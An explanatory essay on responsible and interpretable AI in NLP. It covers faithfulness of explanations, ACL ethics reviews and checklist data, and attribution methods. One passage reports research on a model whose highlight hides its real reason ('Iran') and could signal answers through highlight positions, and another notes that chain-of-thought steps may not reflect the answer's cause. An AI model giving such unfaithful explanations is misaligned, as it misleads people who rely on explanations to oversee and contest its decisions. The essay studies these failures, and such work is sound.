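# Responsible and interpretable AI for language understanding: meaning, methods and evidence

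## What responsible and interpretable mean in language research

Responsible and interpretable AI for language understanding is research on computer systems that interpret text, with two goals besides accuracy. Interpretability research aims to make a system's behaviour or inner workings understandable to people. Responsible AI research covers transparency, ethics and effects on society, including bias, privacy and the risk of misuse. Both are part of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language.

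Neither "responsible" nor "interpretable" has an agreed technical definition, and the combined phrase appears to have none either. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) adopts a common definition of interpretability, the ability to explain a model in terms a human can understand, but acknowledges that the field does not agree on it. The paper cites a 2017 House of Lords review in which expert witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) attributes the problem to two gaps in the common definition. It does not specify what about the model needs explaining (what it knows, or why it gave a certain answer), or who the human is, although a developer looking for a fault and a patient reading a diagnosis need very different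 things.

"Responsible" is defined even more loosely. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition and that many definitions list practices without saying what the concept is. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, found that writers use it interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI".

### What researchers put under the labels

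Research groups' descriptions of their own work show most clearly how much the meanings of these terms vary. King's College London's *Trustworthy AI* page lists only interpretability work: a text classifier with built-in explanations, a method for explaining a classifier's uncertainty, explainable recommender systems and explainable scoring of students' answers. The *Natural Language Processing* page of INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, has a section called "Responsible AI and NLP" that covers social bias, the detection of false statements, defences against jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the balance between making chatbots empathetic and making users emotionally dependent on them, but not interpretability. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible AI* page includes explainable decisions in a long list with human oversight, accessibility and benefit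 to other living beings.

Researchers who try to map the field face the same question of what belongs where. In *Exploring the Landscape of Natural Language Processing Research*, Schopf, Arabi and Matthes (2023) sorted 74,279 NLP papers published between 1952 and 2022 into fields of study. They based the categories on conference topics, 828 hand-labelled papers and more than 20 interviews with researchers. When the interviewed researchers disagreed, the three authors made the decision. Their category "Responsible & Trustworthy NLP" covers fairness, explainability and accountability, as well as energy-efficient methods and methods for languages with little data. They counted 2,322 papers on ethics and 1,671 on explainability and interpretability, compared with 12,922 on machine translation (a paper can fall into several fields).

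The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP, has separate submission areas for ethics, bias and fairness, for interpretability, and for safety in its 2026 main conference call for papers. But ACL also made explainability that year's special theme, and the call gives fairness and responsible deployment as reasons.

Researchers broadly agree that the two goals are connected but disagree on whether interpretability is part of responsibility or a separate goal. The choice affects what counts as evidence. If responsible AI includes explainability by definition, as in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, then a better explanation method makes AI more responsible regardless of how people use it. If the goals are separate, researchers have to show that explanations reduce harm. The second view sets a higher standard for research. It also fits better with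 the principles that Behera and colleagues proposed in 2023 under the name "Responsible Natural Language Processing", because a system could come with excellent explanations and still fail all the other principles. According to *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (2024), the principles include respect for human autonomy, disclosure where a system may strongly influence people, avoidance of harm to marginalised groups, and human oversight from development through to use.

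### Language understanding tasks

Some tasks in this area are old and narrow. Sentiment analysis identifies opinions or emotions in a text, most often whether a review is positive or negative. Text classification assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. In natural language inference, a system decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, "it rains heavily today" entails "it rains today". In question answering and reading comprehension, a system answers a question based on a passage. Fact-checking combines several of these tasks, since the system must compare a claim with evidence and return a verdict.

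A high score on a language understanding task is weak evidence of understanding. Natural language inference depends on the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Lyu and colleagues cite work in which models did fairly well with only the hypothesis, because the people who wrote the test sentences had left statistical cues in them that the models used. One reason to want explanations is to detect this reliance on cues, which accuracy figures cannot reveal.

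For some years, researchers usually took a pre-trained model such as BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, and trained it further on labelled examples of a single task. This produced a classifier with a handful of possible outputs. Prompting came later. The user describes the task in the input, and one model handles many tasks. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) link this change to model design. They describe BERT as an encoder, suited to comprehension, and GPT-4 and its relatives as decoders, which produce text one piece at a time, each conditioned on the pieces before it.

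The shift from classifiers to general language models changed what researchers need to explain. A sentiment classifier returns a probability, and researchers can ask how much each word in the review raised or lowered it. A general language model may return several paragraphs, and it can also produce an explanation of its own answer on request, which older classifiers could not do. Many of the largest models are available only through a company's interface, so outsiders see only inputs and outputs. Lyu and colleagues call explanation methods that can work under this restriction "black-box" and those that need the model's internals "white-box".

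### Four kinds of explanation

In an invented example, a fact-checking model receives the claim "The Harwick Bridge never carried trains" and one sentence of evidence: "Opened in 1921, the Harwick Bridge carried road traffic and a single railway line until 1958." The model's verdict is "refuted". Everything in the table below is also invented.

| Kind of explanation | What a user might see (invented) |
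|---|---|
| Highlight | "railway" 0.34, "line" 0.21, "trains" 0.18, "never" 0.06 |
| Free-text explanation | Refuted. The bridge had a railway line until 1958, so trains did use it. |
| Chain of thought | The claim is that no train ever crossed the bridge. The evidence mentions a railway line on it until 1958. Railway lines carry trains. The verdict is therefore "refuted". |

A highlight marks the input words that mattered most for the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, defines the most common form as a list of attribution scores (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each of the n words or word pieces in the input. The most direct way to obtain the scores is to delete a word and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. In an example from *Research, Collaboration, Impact! Making text classification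 more explainable* (2023), a King's College London feature on the work of the NLP researcher Yulan He, removing "delicious" from "This food is delicious" changes the classification from positive to neutral. Gradient methods measure something similar by differentiating the output with respect to each input word, on the idea that a word matters if a small change in it would change the output a lot.

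Single-word scores leave out relations between words. The bridge verdict depends on matching "trains" in the claim with "railway line" in the evidence, and a score for either term alone cannot express that match. Sun therefore distinguishes two richer forms, one that scores pairs of words and one that scores pairs of longer phrases. For the bridge, the phrase pair would be "never carried trains" and "a single railway line".

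Free-text explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences and can include knowledge that the input does not contain. How much they can reveal depends partly on when the model produces them. In what Sun calls predict-then-explain, the model first produces an answer y from the input x and then an explanation z from both, so z follows the distribution p(z | x, y). Because the answer comes first, the explanation cannot have contributed to it. Other systems produce the explanation first, or use one model trained to generate the two together.

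A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers introduced it mainly to raise accuracy, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. It looks more promising than an explanation written after the answer, since the steps can influence the answer. But the model draws its answer y from p(y | x, r), where x is the question and r is the reasoning. It still has the whole question available when it answers, and nothing forces it to use the steps.

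The fourth kind is an account of the model's internal computation. Madsen and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as identifying parts of a neural network that perform a particular function, such as a group of neurons that copies earlier content into the output. For the bridge verdict, such an account might identify the units that respond to a match between claim and evidence and show that altering them changes the verdict. Altering the units is necessary because, as Lyu and colleagues stress, a model may contain information that it does not use. For example, researchers can often train a small classifier to identify a sentence's grammatical structure from a translation model's internal states. The information is then present in the model, but the model may not use it to translate.

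### Faithful, plausible, useful

Suppose the model behind the bridge verdict had learned a shortcut. Nearly every claim containing "never" in its training data was false, so the model returned "refuted" because of that word, almost regardless of the evidence. The three explanations in the table would be as convincing as before, and the free-text one would still be correct about the bridge, but all three would be wrong about why the model gave its verdict. The highlight gives its lowest score to "never", the word the model relied on. A tester could replace the evidence with a sentence about a bridge that carried only road traffic. If the verdict stayed at "refuted", that would be strong evidence that the railway line was not the reason for the original verdict.

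In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against conflating plausibility and faithfulness, two terms they take from earlier research. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Measuring faithfulness requires further assumptions. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to write what a person would have written, so its explanation may cite evidence that the model did not use to produce its output.

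Usefulness, or utility, is a third property. An explanation is useful if it helps someone do something, such as decide when to overrule the model. It can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a fictional system. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but a milder version needs only some correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right.

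Jacovi and Goldberg make a strong case that even a careful expert cannot spot an unfaithful explanation just by reading it. To judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, the expert would already have to know that reasoning, and so would not need the explanation. On their view, human ratings measure plausibility, even if the raters think they are judging faithfulness.

### Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

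Researchers use two broad strategies to get faithful explanations. One is to build the model so that its structure is the explanation. In a small decision tree, for example, each branch is a rule, and a reader can follow the rules from input to output. The other strategy, called post-hoc, is to train whatever model performs best and then apply a separate explanation method. The gradient scores described above are an example, and they work on almost any neural network.

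The King's text classifier, HINT, belongs to the first camp. In *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, Yan, He and Gui (2022) argue that word-level highlights cannot explain decisions about whole documents, where topics shift and praise mixes with complaint. HINT computes two summaries of every sentence, one with information about the label and one representing the sentence's topics, which it learns without using the labels. It then links sentences on similar topics in a graph, combines them into a representation of the document, and classifies that. The explanation comes from the same computation. For a negative film review of six sentences, it consists of topics such as the actors' performance and the inconsistent plot, each with its own polarity and weight. On three datasets of reviews and news, Yan and colleagues report accuracy on par with the best classifiers of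 the time, and explanations that were more faithful and easier to understand than word-level ones.

Interpretability by design has a mixed record, and much of the doubt concerns attention. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that set how much each element contributes to a sum, and for a while researchers assumed they showed which words mattered. Madsen and colleagues explain that the weights apply to intermediate representations, which may already mix information from several words, so a high weight at the position of "railway" need not mean that the word "railway" mattered. HINT's word-level weights apply to the output of a recurrent network, which can mix information in this way, so the same doubt applies to that layer of its explanations. Only faithfulness tests can settle it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that inherent interpretability is a claim that has to pass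 the same tests as any other.

Post-hoc methods have no control over the model they explain, which makes faithfulness harder to achieve, but they work with the models people use. Madsen and colleagues observe that companies rely on these methods even for insurance and loan decisions, because few firms have the expertise to build a competitive model that is interpretable by design. They judge that neither post-hoc explanation nor interpretability by design has had many successes.

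Explanations that a language model writes about itself fit neither strategy well. Lyu and colleagues class them as "built-in" because they arrive together with the answer. Madsen and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model is interpretable by design only if constraints in its architecture make the explanation emerge from its structure. An ordinary language model has no such constraints. Madsen and colleagues treat models that produce both a prediction and an explanation as a new paradigm, and warn that researchers may once again take faithfulness for granted. The warning seems well placed, since "built-in" suggests a guarantee of faithfulness but here means only that the explanation arrives with the answer.

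### From explanation to accountability

Accountability connects responsible AI to interpretable AI. When a bank refuses a loan or an examiner marks a paper, somebody has to answer for the decision, and they need to know the reasons for it. If a model made the decision, the reasons are inside the model, and an explanation lets the person affected, or a court, judge whether they are acceptable. Palikhe and colleagues make a similar argument for healthcare, finance and law. The King's College London feature applies the idea to marking science exams and suggests that a system that explained its marks would make scoring fairer. This is a hope at this stage, because an explanation makes a mark easier to contest but does not itself change the mark.

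One could measure a hiring system's acceptance rates for men and women and correct any gap without knowing how the system works, but Madsen and colleagues give two reasons why responsibility may still require explanations. First, such measurements require data on gender, race or disability, which the law often restricts and practitioners find hard to get. An explanation may not need these data. If it highlights "Woman's" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club", that is a warning sign even when nobody has recorded the applicant's gender. Second, a metric can only test for a bias that somebody has already thought of. They cite a hospital whose system accepted only applicants with programming experience for jobs entering patient data, and a system that rejected applicants for a clerk's post if they didn't mention floor-buffing.

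These cases are good examples of harms that no standard fairness metric would include. They show that arbitrary filters exist and go unnoticed. They are weaker as evidence for explanation methods, because investigators studying hiring practices found the filters. Whether a highlight or a free-text explanation would have exposed the floor-buffing rule depends on whether the explanation was faithful.

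The argument depends on that condition because accountability needs the real reasons for a decision. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, since a missing explanation at least invites suspicion. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit in which a model relied on race or gender and an unfaithful explanation could hide this, leaving users believing the model was harmless. This can happen without bad intent, but someone could also exploit it deliberately. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Lyu and colleagues also report that users sometimes trust a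 model's decision simply because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation says.

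## What papers, checklists and researcher surveys show

Interpretability is one of the fastest-growing parts of NLP by number of papers. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023 in the interpretability and analysis tracks of the field's two leading conferences, ACL's annual meeting and the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), in *From Insights to Actions*. None of the other tracks they compared grew as quickly. Their definition of interpretability is broad, covering any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally, so a study of where a model fails counts even if it explains no individual answer.

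### Citations and opinions

Mosbach and colleagues tested the common complaint that interpretability research rarely produces anything people can act on and so has little effect on how they build models. They began with every paper at the two conferences from 2018 to 2023 and added every paper that these cite or that cites them, which gave a citation graph of 185,384 papers. For papers from elsewhere, a classifier predicted the track from the title and abstract. It was right only about 60% of the time across all tracks, but it separated interpretability from everything else with 78% and 88% accuracy on two further labelled sets.

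Interpretability papers are relatively well cited. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same conferences. Only the tracks on large language models and on ethics scored higher that year. Interpretability papers also rank second, after papers on large language models, in how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others in the citation graph. Most of their citations come from outside the track, but this is equally true of other tracks.

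Because researchers cite influential interpretability papers mostly as background, Mosbach and colleagues looked at which papers build on the findings. They examined 456 papers from other areas that the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had labelled as strongly influenced by the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and found that over a third proposed new methods. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, which mostly present widely used datasets, models and methods, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability work. Interpretability findings therefore seem to contribute to many ordinary methods, but not to have driven the field's most influential work.

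In the spring of 2024, the second part of the study surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Almost all respondents (133) called interpretability research important. The most popular reason was that it helps people understand what models can and cannot do (90%), followed by explaining models to users (66%) and making models more trustworthy (59%). Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but not impossible.

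The figure of 133 is weak evidence about the field. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and people with no interest in interpretability had little reason to fill it in. PhD students made up 41.3% of respondents. Five respondents were full professors, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research.

The differences between the answers are more informative, since general enthusiasm would raise all of them. Of the respondents, 72% called interpretability very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning, while 31% called it unimportant for engineering large language models. Respondents who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its contribution to progress lower than others did. They may be better judges, but Mosbach and colleagues point out that they may also be judging a different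 sample, because specialists read the average paper and outsiders read only the famous ones.

A quarter of respondents' answers about what was missing mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most frequent complaints were that the work is not useful in practice, does not improve models and gives no guidance on what to do. Some respondents rejected the premise that interpretability has to be useful and regarded it as worthwhile science in its own right. That is a reasonable position for a scientist, but it won't help someone who wants to use explanations to hold a system to account.

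### What "bias" means in these answers

The 72% figure is the survey's best evidence that researchers see the two goals as connected, but it is less clear what the respondents were agreeing to. Mosbach and colleagues' examples of interpretability work that led to new methods include bias-reduction methods that cite datasets for measuring stereotypes in language models. These datasets count as interpretability and analysis under the broad definition, but they measure what a model does without explaining why. Some of the apparent link between interpretability and bias may therefore come from measurement rather than explanation. Experiments that use explanations to reduce bias are a separate body of evidence.

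In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined 146 NLP papers that analyse bias and found that the motivations were often vague or inconsistent. Many papers did not explain why the behaviour they called biased was harmful, or to whom. Their methods of measuring bias also often fitted the stated motivation poorly. One paper might use "bias" to mean that a system works less well for speakers of some dialects, and another to mean that it associates certain jobs with men. Blodgett and colleagues recommended that authors state which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why. A survey question about "bias" in general is vague in the same way, because two respondents can both tick "very important" with different problems in mind.

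ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system for ACL's conferences, now tells authors who analyse bias in a model to state which definition of bias they use and why, and refers them to the criticism by Blodgett and colleagues.

### From a code of ethics to a checklist

Formal rules on responsibility arrived late in NLP. In March 2020, ACL adopted the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, and added that members who see a breach should consider reporting it. EMNLP 2020 was the first ACL conference to refer authors to the code.

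The 2021 conference of ACL's North American chapter (NAACL) went further and set up a full ethics review. The chairs of its ethics committee recruited 38 reviewers from 22 countries. Ordinary reviewers flagged 156 papers, about 8% of submissions, as raising concerns. The ethics chairs dropped the flags that had no substance and sent 113 papers to the committee. They assigned each paper two ethics reviewers, neither from the authors' country, because they worried about repercussions for reviewers. For the 30 papers that still had a good chance on scientific grounds, the ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 if the authors made changes, and rejecting 4. The programme chairs, who made the decisions, accepted seven papers conditionally and eventually rejected one of them, according to Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021) in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*.

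Later conferences kept the review. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that helps future chairs estimate their workload, gives these numbers among others:

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Accepted on condition | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
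| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| European chapter 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The NAACL 2021 figures are recommendations, the 51 for ACL 2024 include papers with only minor issues, and the 2026 chair was unsure about the outcome. Several other conferences reported nothing. Still, rejection on ethical grounds is clearly rare. This fits the aims of the NAACL chairs, who described the review as a way to improve papers and thought a punitive process would be counterproductive. It also means that the number of rejections can't show how much effect the review had. The effect would have to appear in how authors changed their papers or in projects they never started, and the table covers neither.

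The first review started an argument about whether NLP needed one. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, report that some researchers considered it superfluous because American university ethics boards already covered the same issues. Rogers and colleagues disagreed because laws and institutional practices differ between countries, those boards are discouraged from considering the long-term impact of research, and NLP researchers hardly use them. The paper cites a finding that fewer than 0.8% of NLP studies since 2006 had sought a board's approval.

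Their proposed checklist for the responsible use of data became one of three sources for the Responsible NLP Checklist, along with an earlier checklist on reproducibility and one from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced that the combined checklist would replace separate ones on ethics and reproducibility. The 2022 programme chairs explained in NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* that they wanted reviewers to flag ethical issues earlier and more consistently, and did not want ethics to be an afterthought to the technical review.

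The form has 23 questions, of which five are headings such as "Did you run computational experiments?" and 18 are subquestions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". If they answer "yes", they give the section that contains the information. If they answer "no", they give a reason or supply what is missing. ACL Rolling Review may reject a paper unread if its authors systematically leave these details out, but a "no" with a proper reason is not grounds for rejection. The form is meant to make authors disclose what they did and think about it.

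One subquestion concerns documentation, and its guidance recommends data statements and model cards, which Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025), in *Practising responsibility*, list among the best practices to have emerged in the field. A data statement describes the people whose language is in a dataset, including where they come from and their basic demographics, and the population that the dataset is meant to represent. Rogers and colleagues show why this matters with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose training text came from pages linked on Reddit and so reflected mainly the outlook of young white men. They argue that a perfectly representative sample is impossible, but that anybody can write down who is missing from it. A model card is a short document that sets out a model's intended uses, how its developers evaluated it and where it performs poorly. Neither document explains how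 the model reaches a particular answer. For example, a bank could learn from a model card that a model is less accurate for some applicants and still not know why the model turned one of them down.

### What authors write on the form

Until 2025, normally only reviewers and organisers saw the completed Responsible NLP checklists. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers announced that they would publish the checklists with every accepted paper. They hoped that authors would think harder about their answers if these were public.

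Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklist forms for 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers, with 73,922 answers in total. The main track had 1,809 of these papers, and the other 1,405 were in Findings, which takes papers with a narrower contribution or a less thorough evaluation. They used a language model to read the forms and found three errors when they checked 71 forms by hand. In the main track, 57.8% of answers were "yes", 11.3% "no" and 30.9% "not applicable".

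Authors answered "yes" much more often to questions about limitations, datasets and experiments than to those about risks and the treatment of human annotators. Jinnath and Zhao take this as a sign that ethics is still an afterthought. The annotator figures are low partly because authors who used no annotators cannot properly answer "yes" to those questions. The question on risks applies to every paper, so its low figure is stronger evidence for their interpretation.

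Jinnath and Zhao report that 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" in the main track were "poor or bad-faith". Of 2,074 justifications, they classed the 213 that were empty and the 721 that had one to ten words as failures, and everything longer as adequate. They acknowledge that a ten-word reason can be good. One of the two sample justifications in their appendix, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail. The NAACL chairs had also told authors that they did not need to write long justifications. The word count cannot separate a lazy answer from a concise one, and it would pass a long answer that missed the point. The empty justifications, about a tenth of the total, are much better evidence of carelessness.

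Jinnath and Zhao also report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. But when authors were asked whether they had discussed risks, the answer was "no" for only 223 main-track papers, about 12%, so most of the 53% had probably chosen "not applicable". For example, Garg, Prasad and colleagues (2025) marked the question as not applicable and left the explanation blank in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the form they completed for a paper on evaluating AI-generated peer reviews.

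Whether "not applicable" is an evasion depends on the paper. The official guidance expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to one. "Not applicable" may be an honest answer for a paper on the grammar of subordinate clauses, but it is harder to defend for a system that evaluates peer reviews, which could affect people's careers. Nobody can tell how many of the 53% are evasions without reading the papers. A "yes" doesn't guarantee that a paper discusses risks either, since Jinnath and Zhao found authors who cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical shortcomings.

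They also looked for contradictions, such as authors who said they had neither used nor created any datasets, code or models but then said they had documented them. The abstract gives the share of checklists with a contradiction as 6%, but the results section reports 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%) and 18.1% of Findings checklists. The higher figures seem safer to use because they come with a full breakdown by section of the form. The contradictions are evidence of haste more than dishonesty, because the authors gained nothing by them. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form should disable the subquestions once an author answers "no" to the heading.

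However, authors who believe that ticking "yes" improves their chances of acceptance have an incentive to do so. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis of 10,405 submissions that used the older reproducibility checklist. It found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, and that some authors gave the same answer to every item. The correlation doesn't show that answering "yes" helped, because better papers may disclose more.

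*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined what papers disclose about human annotation, the work of labelling texts or rating a system's outputs. The researchers used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They had first checked on a smaller set that the model agreed with expert labels about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Papers often reported how annotators were recruited and how much text they worked through, but often left out their pay, training and language proficiency, and how far they agreed with each other.

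Reporting improved over the period. The checklist, the ethics reviews and much public argument about crowdworkers' pay all arrived midway through, so the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The omissions were especially common in studies where people evaluate a model's output. Interpretability studies that use human ratings of explanations are of this type, and a reader who doesn't know who the raters were can't tell who found the explanations convincing.

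### No question about explanations

None of the 18 subquestions is about whether anyone can explain a model's decisions. Two cover limitations and risks, six cover datasets and other artifacts, four cover experiments, five cover annotators and participants, and one covers the use of AI assistants. The guidance on risks gives fairness, privacy and security as examples, but not opacity. The checklist promotes transparency about the research, such as how many parameters a model has and what the annotators earned. An author could truthfully answer "yes" to every question for a model that screens loan applications, even if nobody understands its decisions. Researchers who propose a new explanation method fill in the same form, which has no question about whether the explanations are faithful.

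The people who drafted the form had access to the idea. Rogers and colleagues note that European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. They discuss this requirement under transparency, but their proposed checklist has no item on it, which is understandable in a paper about data.

The 72% in the survey suggests that researchers see a connection between the goals, and ACL justified its 2026 theme of explainability partly by fairness. The checklist has no question on interpretability, but it also has none on whether a system is fair or accurate, only on what the authors disclosed and discussed. Authors can therefore complete the field's main procedure for responsible research without addressing interpretability or how the goals are connected.

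A question about explanations would also be harder to write than one about licences. A reviewer can check whether an author has named a dataset's licence. To ask whether a paper's explanations are faithful, ACL would need a test that researchers accept. In about one in ten of the answers about what interpretability lacks, researchers complained that the field has no consensus on reliable methods. Without that consensus, a "yes" would mean only that the authors had run a test they chose themselves.

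## Theory: definitions of faithfulness and the limits of word scores

Researchers have no agreed test of faithfulness, partly because they have no formal definition of it. A faithful explanation reflects the process that produced the output, but it is unclear what a model's reasoning process consists of or how to compare two such processes. Jacovi and Goldberg examined how researchers were testing explanations and identified three assumptions, often unstated, behind the tests.

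### Three assumptions behind the tests

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a researcher can test an explanation method by training a second model to copy the predictions of the first and applying the method to both. If the explanations differ, the method is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption with the example of sorting algorithms, which return the same list by different steps. One program might swap neighbouring items until the list is in order, while another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. A method that explained both programs identically would be wrong about at least one of them.

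It is safer to assume that models that reason in the same way make the same predictions than to assume the converse. So if an explanation can produce its own predictions, as a small decision tree can, and they differ from the model's, it does not fully account for the model's reasoning. Researchers use the term "fidelity" for the rate at which the explanation's predictions match the model's.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If it holds, an explanation that changes a lot after a tiny change to the input is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues give a counterexample with two cat photographs that differ only in the length of the fur. A model could recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears, and be equally confident about both. The explanations would then differ because the reasoning did. They also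 cite experiments in which language models gave the same label to sentences with similar meanings but used different reasoning. The assumption is also harder to apply to text, which has no equivalent of changing a few pixels imperceptibly. Two words that look like synonyms to a person may have very different representations in the model.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Highlights rely on it, as do tests that delete the highlighted words and check how the output changes. The phrase "not good" is a counterexample because the effect of "good" depends on the word before it. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse the assumption but include it because parts of the literature use it.

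### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

It is easy to find cases that violate each of the three assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers spent too much effort looking for them. Many papers constructed a case in which some method failed and concluded that the method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every method will fail in some case, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and leaves information out, so there must be inputs for which it is inaccurate. Finding another counterexample therefore does little to show whether a method is good enough to use.

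They propose measuring how faithful a method is for each model and task, since a method might work well for film reviews and badly for question answering. They also suggest measuring it by region of the input space, so that a researcher could say with some confidence that the explanation of a particular decision is faithful even if the method sometimes fails elsewhere.

The argument is convincing for any explanation short enough to read. Lyu and colleagues point out that a copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it. However, a scale needs a unit of measurement, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave others to define one. The two scales also serve different people. A developer choosing between methods can use an average over a task, but somebody who has been refused a loan needs to know whether the explanation of that one decision is faithful. A method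 that is faithful 90% of the time is of limited help to that person unless someone can tell whether it is faithful in their case.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that even a perfectly faithful highlight could mislead, because people read intentions into it. They draw on psychology, including a 1944 experiment in which participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Someone who sees marked words in a text likewise assumes that the model picked them for a purpose. The usual definition of faithfulness does not require this assumption to be correct.

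Their case study is a model with two parts. A selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor uses only those words to produce the answer. Researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor received no other words. But the selector receives the whole text and may already have determined the answer. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It has also learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received, but not that "Iran" was the reason for the answer.

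A selector could even signal the answer through the positions of the words it chooses, for example by marking the start of the text for one class and the end for another. To test whether real systems leave such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the marked positions alone. For one system, it correctly predicted the model's output on 69% of film reviews, compared with 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this shows the positions contain information about the output, but not that the predictor uses it.

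They distinguish two natural readings of a highlight. A reader may take it as a summary of everything the decision was based on, or as evidence supporting a decision already made. The two-part design guarantees neither reading. They propose that the predictor first make its decision from the full text. The selector then looks for words that support the decision, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same answer when given only those words. This guarantees the evidence reading without reducing accuracy, whereas the two-part models they examined usually made more errors than ordinary ones.

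The guarantee is narrow. In the Iran example, "disappointed" could pass the final check, since a predictor would probably call that word negative on its own. The word would indeed be enough for a negative verdict, but a reader could still believe that it was the reason for the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many highlights can pass the check. They suggest choosing highlights that explain why the model preferred one class to a specific other class, because people usually want explanations of that kind.

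### How methods calculate word scores

An attribution score is easy to misread in the same way. A reader who sees +0.2 next to a word has to guess what the number means, which depends on how it was calculated.

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. If f(x) is the model's output for a text x, the score of a word is f(x) minus the output for the same text without that word.

Gradient methods measure how a language model's output responds to small changes in a word's embedding, the list of numbers the model first turns the word into. One pass back through the network gives the gradients for every word, so the method takes little computation. But gradients describe only the effect of very small changes. If the model's output has levelled off at high confidence, the gradient can be close to zero even for a word that the answer depends on.

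Integrated gradients address this by adding up gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline b, often an input of all zeros, to the real input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. For text, each number in an embedding is a feature, and researchers usually add up the scores of all the numbers that belong to a word.

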